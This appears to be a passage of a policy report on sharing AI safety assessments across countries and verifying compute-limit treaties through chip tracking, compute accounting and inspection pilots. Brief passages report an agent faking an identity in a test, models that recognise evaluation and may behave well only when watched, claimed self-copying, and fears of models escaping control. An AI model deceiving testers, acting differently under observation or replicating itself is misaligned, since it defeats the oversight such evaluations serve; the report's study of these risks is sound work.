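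The institutes did not share the work equally. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and Britain led parts of all three exercises and ran models in each. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. The United States took no part in that exercise. The reports do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles, though Canada could certainly afford to run models. The division matters because a country that cannot run its own tests can do little about its doubts, as with the 737 MAX.

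Joint work since then has mostly focused on methods or involved only two institutes. The July 2026 guidance cites a joint British and American paper on how to analyse test logs. Singapore AISI describes a joint evaluation with South Korea's institute of the risk that agents leak data.

### Why a result may not transfer

The set-up of a test can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Neither figure is the model's "real" ability. A government that wants to compare models should use the standard score, while one that fears what a determined user could achieve should look at the higher one. A government that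 receives only a number cannot tell which set-up produced it.

NAAIMES separates how a model produces its answers from how testers grade them. It advises testers to always grade every model the same way, but lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the receiving country to judge whether a foreign tester tried hard enough to find that limit.

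The computing budget raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10 per cent of independent attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10 per cent, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The higher figure better estimates the risk from a criminal who can keep trying in private, and the lower one the risk from an agent whose first failure would set off an alarm. The 2025 cyber tests found little benefit from a larger budget, but the models were fairly weak, and NAAIMES cites other British research in which larger budgets raised success rates.

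Testers may not be sure which version of a model they are testing. Companies update models under the same name, and different cloud providers may run the same model with shorter memory or with its weights rounded to save money. A tester may therefore examine a weaker model than the one customers use or the one the developer keeps for its own staff.

Testers' level of access to a model matters at least as much. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a question about a pathogen that it could answer well. Testers using the public version would record the refusal, and a reader who saw only that result might conclude that the model had no dangerous knowledge. Testers using a helpful-only version would find the knowledge, and those who can inspect the model's internal workings may learn still more.

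Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In the 2025 exercise, an agent created a false identity for an official application while remarking that it was important to use "such simulations" responsibly. A model that breaks rules because it thinks nothing is real can look worse than it is. The greater worry is a model that behaves well only because it is being watched. Ten institutes could test such a model, agree exactly and all be wrong. Repeating a test abroad protects against a careless tester, but it does little to detect this behaviour.

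Institutes in the same country sometimes disagree. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. A treaty that imposed restrictions once a model could copy itself would have needed a rule for choosing between the two findings.

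### What an exchangeable assessment would contain

No government has adopted a standard format for sending an AI safety assessment abroad. The exercises and the network's guidance suggest fairly clearly what such a format would need.

| Part | What it should record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Exact version, provider and running conditions, ideally with a digital fingerprint of the weights | The receiving country applies the result to a different model |
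| Method | Version of the test, prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring rules | It mistakes a weak effort for a weak model |
| Raw results | Every input, output and action, including failed runs, and the grader's own logs | It cannot find errors like Singapore's in the pilot |
| Uncertainty | Number of tasks, repeated runs, margin of error, and disagreement between graders | It treats a chance difference as real |
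| Safeguards | Which ones were on, how testers tried to get round them, and for how long | It mistakes a refusal for ignorance |
| Access and independence | What testers could see, on what terms, and any financial ties to the developer | It cannot judge what the testers might have missed |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that end the assessment's validity earlier | It relies on an assessment of last year's product |

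NAAIMES already recommends most of the technical records, including full logs and the exact version of the test code. The terms of access come from a separate debate about evaluators who work inside AI companies. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that these evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access, and that no company make their payment depend on what they find. A foreign government would have the same reasons to want those assurances.

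The expiry condition is the hardest part to write. A fixed period, such as six months, is simple, but a developer can change a model substantially in a week. It would be better to add a list of events that would also trigger expiry: further training, new tools, a much larger computing budget for each task, the removal of a safeguard, or the discovery of a way around one. The last two could make a sound assessment misleading without any change to the weights. Someone would have to tell the receiving country when such an event occurred, and the developer would usually know first.

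Even a complete assessment would transfer only evidence, as the OECD's exchange of chemical data does. Preparing one would also take more work than publishing a score, so small institutes may struggle to do it. NAAIMES leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise.

### Results that testers cannot publish

Much of this file may be secret, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions that might help someone make one. Publishing the questions also spoils the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous data and details of successful attacks on safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is enough for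 the public, but a foreign regulator that cannot see the questions has to take the test's quality on trust.

Governments could share such material in confidence, or two institutes could each write a secret set of questions on the same subject and compare the scores. If the scores agreed, each institute would have some reason to trust the other's test without having seen it. Comparing scores would save less effort than full recognition, because both institutes would need access to the model.

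The joint exercises largely avoided the separate problem of commercial secrets by using public tests and mostly open models. They also did not disclose which model had earned which score. The multilingual report names Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but calls them A and B in its results, and the report on agents does not name its models. This anonymity may have helped the institutes work together, since the aim was to improve methods, but it also means that governments cannot use the reports to make decisions about a particular model.

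An assessment of an unreleased frontier model would be far more sensitive, because it might reveal when a company plans to launch a product or how the model's safeguards can fail. A company that gives this information to a friendly testing institute may object if the institute passes it to a foreign authority that could fine the company.

### The Oxford proposals for London and Brussels

Britain and the EU face exactly this situation. The EU AI Office is a regulator that can investigate breaches of the law. The British institute studies models and advises government, but it enforces nothing. In March 2025 a policy brief from Oxford, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, set out how the two could divide their work. It distinguishes four levels of engagement:

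- Collaboration means solving a problem together. The brief suggests joint tests of models after release, shared standards, and staff who rotate between the offices.
- Coordination means adjusting separate work so that it fits together, for example by agreeing who tests which system and how to report results.
- Communication means passing on information, such as reports of incidents, without expecting the other side to act on it.
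- Separation means working alone, above all on tests that need secret information or deep access to a model.

Thurnherr and colleagues list mutual recognition of test results under collaboration. They suggest starting with a specific memorandum on making results compatible, and think the AI Office could benefit from Britain's experience with tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They also expect the two sides to set different limits for some risks, to suit domestic priorities. Mutual recognition would still work if it covered only the evidence, since each side could apply its own limit to the same score.

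The proposal leaves a gap because the brief keeps the most sensitive tests separate, and those tests matter most for deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous. Recognition would therefore begin with less sensitive tests of released models, which a second country can fairly easily repeat anyway. That may still be the right place to begin, because a regulator that has run tests itself is better able to judge someone else's. When the brief appeared, the AI Office had not carried out a technical evaluation, whereas Britain had tested 16 models. Four months later, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the Office was one of three members running the cyber tests on agents.

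As of December 2026, no institute in the network is legally bound to accept another's finding. The UK-US memorandum describes what the two institutes intend to do together, and the network's guidance is advisory. In the United States, even the tests are voluntary for developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Statutory audits can bind a company, but they do not oblige a foreign institute to accept the auditor's conclusion.

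### Countries that cannot see the model

Sharing assessments helps only if someone outside the company has made one. Bello argues that the most capable models are often unreleased, and that Canada and the EU should use their summit in Montreal to jointly demand visibility into them. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 showed that an unreleased model can still attack outsiders.

She also gives a reason not to rely on companies' own warnings. Anthropic had promised stronger precautions if a model could significantly help certain groups to create and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that, on "a very literal reading", a new model met that description, but said the model did not pose the level of risk it had in mind. It rewrote the threshold in May. The company disclosed the problem and may well have been right about the risk, but a foreign government had no independent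 way to check.

A developer's home government could tell partners that a model had passed an agreed threshold and share the assessment, while withholding the weights and the most dangerous test questions. This would expose fewer secrets than giving ten institutes access to the model, which partly addresses the Oxford brief's concern that wider sharing creates more opportunities for theft. Partners would still depend on the home government's willingness to report bad news about its own companies.

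Canada and the EU have limited means of insisting on shared visibility. Access to their markets is valuable to a company with a product to sell, but much less so when the company intends to use a model only internally. Most of the leading developers are American, so in practice shared visibility would require their consent or the US government's.

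## Detecting undeclared training: verification research since 2023

Sharing assessments only helps with declared models. A permit system also needs a way to find developers who train without permission, and governments will not want to rely on a rival's word that it has no such developers. Since 2023, researchers have worked out several detection methods in some detail, and in 2026 small teams began testing equipment.

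### Snapshots, transcripts and random checks

An inspector who walks through a data centre cannot see whether a chip is training a model, let alone whether the model is over a legal limit. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed making the chips keep evidence that would be hard to fake afterwards. (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022.) The scheme has five steps:

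1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner keeps this snapshot. The chip stores only a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the weights but would be different if they were.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
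4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript of the run that led to those weights. Inspectors check it, partly by repeating some of the training.
5. A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used and on what data, so inspectors can tell whether it broke the rules. They treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

The scheme relies on even one chip's share of the weights containing millions of numbers, all of which depend on the whole history of the run. It would probably be very difficult to invent an innocent history that ends in exactly the same numbers, though Shavit calls this difficulty plausible rather than proven.

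Inspectors need only a sample of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly performs 10^25 FLOP beyond the legal limit within 30 days. Even at full speed this takes about 3,860 chips, or 3.9 per cent of its stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will hold at least one incriminating hash. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.7 per cent chance of exposing the run, and the chance that n chips all miss it is:

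(1 − 0.037)^n

If inspectors examine 62 chips, the chance of missing a training run falls just below 10 per cent. To achieve the same for a run a hundred times smaller, they would have to examine about 6,300 chips. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

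Shavit's 30-day period happens to match the IAEA's detection goal for separated plutonium, but it starts at the end of the run, when the developer may already have copied the weights. To catch a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to look for runs at a fraction of the limit and sample chips continuously, which would require more inspections.

Shavit identified several problems that remained to be solved. A chip's software cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already on the market lacked the necessary security features. A state with unlimited physical access to a chip can also defeat its internal protections, so inspectors would have to examine chips by hand.

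### What inspectors could use today

Three longer studies have added to the list of methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) catalogues ways to locate chips, to show that known chips are not performing a large training run, and to confirm the results of model tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle reveal a violation by itself, so a violator would have to evade all six. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, examines whether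 states could verify different kinds of agreement.

The methods fall into four groups.

| Group | Usable now | Needs research or construction |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Declarations, counts by inspectors, factory and sales records | Remote location checks that a hostile state cannot defeat |
| Monitoring at the data centre | Resident inspectors, cameras, switching chips off | Secure network taps, power sensors, tamper-proof enclosures |
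| Re-running declared work | Small pilots only | Computers that both sides trust, and tests for faked records |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Satellites, interviews, reporting channels | Evidence of how often they would succeed |

Researchers seem to disagree about how soon an agreement could start. Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, although most of the methods they catalogue need years of research. Harack and colleagues say that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The difference comes mostly from what they expect governments to tolerate. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that states will use the same computers for military and intelligence work and will insist on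 keeping that work secret. If both are right, governments could verify an agreement soon only by letting foreign inspectors into their most sensitive data centres.

### Keeping track of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to spot, and several small ones can work together on one model, but all advanced chips come from a few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors would first count the existing chips, then record each new one as it left the factory, and use cameras to check that declared chips stayed where they were.

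Timing a chip's replies could also help to verify its location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. The method reveals only a rough location, which may make it more acceptable, but it depends on the owner being unable to extract the key from the chip.

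The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, may soon make a weaker form of tracking American law. It aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China by requiring exporters to confirm where chips are through inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the company never put this in writing.

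The bill passed a House committee in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, it was one of three chip bills that senators expected to add to the annual defence bill, according to Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three such bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Even if the bill became law, tracking would not begin at once, because a version published in June gives the Commerce Department up to a year to write the final rules (House Rules Committee, 2026).

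Such a law would help American officials find American chips. An international inspectorate would need the same information about every manufacturer's chips, including Huawei's, and China is unlikely to accept a tracking system that the United States controls. Tracking also has to start at the factory. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Location signals on exported Nvidia chips would not have prevented that.

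### Accounting for what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owner to account for their time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and it resembles the balance that nuclear inspectors draw up for plutonium:

Unexplained compute = what the chips could have done − work that inspectors have confirmed − confirmed idle time

A data centre with 50,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of this, about 8 × 10^24 FLOP remain unexplained. The audit could therefore be enough to verify a treaty limit of 10^25 FLOP per run, but not a limit of 10^24, because the unexplained computation would be enough for several runs of that size.

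Inspectors can confirm declared work by repeating some of it. They take an intermediate version of the model from the developer's records, run the next stretch of training themselves, and check whether the result matches the next recorded version. Repeating everything would take as much computing power as the original training, so they would choose stretches at random. Two honest runs may not match exactly, so inspectors have to allow for small differences. Baker and colleagues list detecting records designed to exploit such partial checks among the main unsolved problems.

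Network taps and sensors provide evidence that does not come from the developer's own files. A tap copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. A power meter gives a rough idea of how heavily the chips were used. Both can be installed alongside existing chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might be designed and installed within months with a focused effort, while new security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a useful share of the world's chips.

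Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on most chips. Chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and a very slow one to the outside. Each set could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large run. Inspectors would mainly have to check the cables and would not need to look at any code. The approach would become less reliable if researchers found ways to train with much less communication.

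A large training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might report it even if instruments miss it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to California Insider's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*. Nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team and could punish informers. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but using that evidence may expose its source, as with challenge inspections.

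### How large a cluster could stay hidden?

All these methods work best on chips that inspectors already know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) examines how eight proposals for controlling AI hardware would deal with chips they don't know about. It divides the task into three problems: stopping people from using monitored chips to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, and two of the eight include no method for finding hidden chips.

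Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could still monitor known chips under a very low compute limit, because each chip is already supervised and inspectors can shut down a whole site if they cannot tell what it is being used for. Tracking new chips should also remain possible while so few factories can make them. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the limit falls, because a smaller cluster is then enough to exceed it.

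They illustrate the problem with data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Chips are harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

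A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In a small test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above that power level and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 nothing distinctive is visible from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though hiding one near the upper end would be difficult.

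How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The table shows how long clusters of three sizes would take to reach different limits.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
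| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Four of the eight proposals would make training illegal above a set limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A limit of 10^27 looks enforceable against a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, which would be obsolete before it finished the training run. The same cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month, and a cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could reach 10^24 in the same time. Lower limits prohibit more of the dangerous training but are much harder to enforce. A state that wanted a limit of 10^24 would have to rely on its intelligence services to find clusters that satellites miss, or accept that some violations would go undetected.

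Good chip tracking would shrink the problem over time. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for chips made before the treaty, which gradually wear out and become obsolete. The most dangerous period would therefore be the first few years.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single piece of public research, so smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also note that they did little work on deliberate concealment and left out ordinary graphics cards and processors. They did not consider legal or commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what governments would do after finding a violation.

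### Better methods and scattered chips

The table assumes that training methods do not improve. If they became ten times as efficient within a year, the owner of a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could wait for the better methods and then match today's 10^27 FLOP run with 10^26 FLOP. That run would take 289 days, so the owner would finish in less than two years, including the wait, instead of eight. The owner would need access to those methods, which companies may keep secret. Still, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, such progress forces states to keep lowering the limit, which moves even a high limit towards the range where hidden clusters are hard to find.

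Distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on the same model, makes the size of any single site less informative. Ten sites of 1,000 chips have the same total capacity as one of 10,000, although slower communication between sites would waste some of it. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres for this reason. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will work with almost no loss, so that their proposals would still work if it did. This is a sensible way to design a treaty, but it gives inspectors many more sites to check.

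Rodriguez and Cox summarise a more optimistic argument from the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China. The plan assumes that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared projects. But if the remaining 1 per cent corresponds to about 200,000 of the 20.2 million chips, and each equals an H100, together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. These chips would normally belong to many different owners, so no single project is likely to control them all.

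Whether this small remainder matters depends on what governments fear. A secret project with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power is a modest threat if governments mainly fear that a rival will overtake them. But if they fear that any model above a certain capability could help to cause a pandemic or escape control, the project could be dangerous even though it lags behind the leaders.

### Checking a model without seeing it

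Inspectors with full access to a data centre could steal what they see, and some of the work there may be military. A government could reasonably refuse an inspection for these reasons even if it was following the rules, which gives any government breaking them an excuse to refuse too.

The proposed solution lets inspectors check facts about the data without seeing it. As work runs, the data centre gives the inspectors hashes of the data, while the owner keeps the originals. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner loads the matching originals into a separate computer at a neutral site that both sides have built and guarded. This computer confirms that the originals match the hashes, so the owner cannot substitute harmless data. It then runs agreed tests and releases only the result, for example that the model stayed below the limit.

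Some of the technology needed for verification exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that protects data while the chip works on it and lets outsiders confirm which program is running. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated an exchange in which they inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data without revealing that data. They were cooperating, however, and rival governments would have much stronger reasons to cheat.

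The main difficulty is trusting the chips themselves. An advanced chip has billions of parts, and according to Harack and colleagues nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it. China and the United States might each fear hidden weaknesses in the other's chips. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system meant to work without any chip that both sides trust. Each side would repeat the important calculations on its own simple devices and compare the answers. Guards and cameras would protect the equipment, and secret data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Cankaya wants the system to fit existing data centres and cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

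The system would not need to catch every violation. Cankaya assumes that a member of a treaty wants to cheat without being noticed, which makes cheating a bad bet when:

Chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Random checks can cheaply raise the chance of detection, but how much a state loses if it is caught depends on the penalties that other states are willing to impose.

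False alarms may be harder to deal with than missed violations. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even if it wrongly flagged only one in a million, inspectors would have to explain at least one false alarm a day. A mismatch does not show whether the cause was a fault or fraud. The agreement would soon collapse if states treated every mismatch as cheating, but if they routinely excused mismatches as faults, a cheat could use the same excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and to agree on a series of steps for finding the cause of a mismatch, each revealing a little more information.

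Baker and colleagues also warn that verification equipment could help a government spy on companies or shut down a rival's computers. They suggest limiting verification to uses of thousands of chips over several months, and requiring several parties to approve any action the equipment can take.

### The trials of 2026

Engineers have started to build parts of such a system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes a pilot it is preparing that combines network taps with the re-running of declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo has also tested a way to show that a computer's memory holds nothing undeclared. Inspectors give the computer a starting number, from which it must calculate enough data to fill its whole memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time to recalculate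 them. If the computer answers correctly within that time, its memory had almost no room for anything else.

The method works but may be slow. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from tests on H200 hardware, that clearing the working memory of a newer server unit, Nvidia's GB200 tray, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes. A data centre could probably tolerate an occasional 43-minute pause, but losing a day each time would be expensive. Amodo is looking at wiping disks in parallel and keeping storage separate from the chips.

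Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes what may be the most informative trial so far, though its results are still to come. In the trial, Lucid fits monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The equipment should show where the chips are, which model they have loaded and whether they are doing the declared work. The institute's security experts will try to defeat it, using a test plan that Lucid does not see beforehand, and will publish the results even if the equipment fails. Lucid has allowed 18 months for the project.

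Lucid calls this "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the trial cannot detect undeclared chips elsewhere. It also cites a status report by Amodo, which says that the basic algorithms have advanced well but that the security of the computers that re-run work, the installation of taps and physical inspections are "not on track". Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, raises practical questions that are still open, including whether an optical signal would need amplifying after a tap splits it and how quickly factories could make taps fast enough for modern data centres.

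These gaps seem to result more from a lack of money and engineers than from a scientific barrier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration version of its gateway device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants industry and the American testing centre, CAISI, to lead a consortium that would provide shared test hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre. But a working demonstration would not show how accurate the equipment is at full size. Lucid aims to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. On 16 chips, that is less than two chips' worth of work, but the same error at a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a month.

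## Draft treaties of 2025 and 2026: how a training run would be approved

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 mostly left open how an application to train a model would proceed, but some later drafts set out the steps. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while leaving existing AI in use. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

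### Limits on training and on chips

The MIRI draft sets its limits far below the size of a frontier run.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval beforehand, then monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition, with possible exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model (post-training) above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition, with possible exceptions |
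| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them much further. The draft's commentary cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. That treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

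Under the draft, states would assume that anyone who exceeds a limit without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. The American consultants of 1946 had also wanted to spare their inspectors that task.

The limit on chips should make an illegal run very slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of their peak speed they perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the time they need to reach the monitored threshold is:

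10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times larger than one of 10^22, would take almost five years. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. On either estimate, the owner of an undeclared cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone, but would need years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues accept that smaller runs could go undeclared.

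The post-training limit looks weaker. The same 16 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months at the slower speed and 73 days at the faster one, so someone with half a million dollars' worth of unmonitored chips could download a powerful model and train it past the limit in that time. Scher and colleagues say that the limit on clusters may have to be lowered, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. That would double these times but also mean searching for even smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues already expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find.

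### An application from start to finish

Suppose Brazil has joined the agreement and a Brazilian university wants to train a Portuguese-language model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take about two weeks on 1,000 H100s. Because the run exceeds 10^22 FLOP, the Brazilian government must report it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

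The agency's staff examine the code and data at the data centre or through a secure system that the agency has approved. They work under supervision, a log records what they open, and safeguards prevent copying. If the staff do not get enough access to the data, the agency can refuse the run for that reason alone. The agency also approves a set of small changes that the university may make during training, and the university reports each one it makes.

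Next, American and Chinese inspectors go to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the agency. Training can begin only after both countries' inspectors approve it in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors are not allowed to take away data or storage devices.

During training, the agency can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model), and later it can ask for the finished model. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order the university to pause the run until the agency considers it safe, and can extend the order to a whole class of runs. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the agency may also test new models securely to decide whether the training limits should change. It would keep the details secret unless its head decided that releasing them was necessary to reduce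 the risk of human extinction.

Before training, inspectors mostly check facts, such as how large the run is and whether its methods are on the list. They don't have to forecast the model's capabilities. But the draft does not limit the grounds for refusal, so China could block the Brazilian run over an unrelated trade dispute. Brazil could then use the treaty's dispute procedure, which gives a government five days to answer an inquiry, but the arbitrator would probably be a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

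### Two governments with a veto

That body, the Executive Council, sets policy and the budget, appoints the agency's Director-General, approves challenge inspections and can admit more members. Its decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the agency's actions. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this power because they think no agreement could work without both, and because a small council can change the rules quickly.

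The Director-General can change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Suppose researchers discover a training method that is ten times as efficient, and the Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If China objects, the old threshold returns after 30 days. US inspectors could still refuse every declared run between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, including those in China. Either government could therefore impose a stricter limit in practice than the one in the treaty, but both would have to agree to relax a limit.

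A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same numerical limits but distributes power differently.

| | MIRI paper | Book treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones |
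| Most council decisions | Consensus | Majority |
| Who approves a run | American and Chinese inspectors | An International Superintelligence Agency |
| If the reviewers do not respond | The run cannot start | The run may start after 30 days |
| Who receives information about a lawful run | The agency, the United States and China | The agency |
| Exceptions for larger runs | The agency, unless a council member vetoes them | Two thirds of the council |

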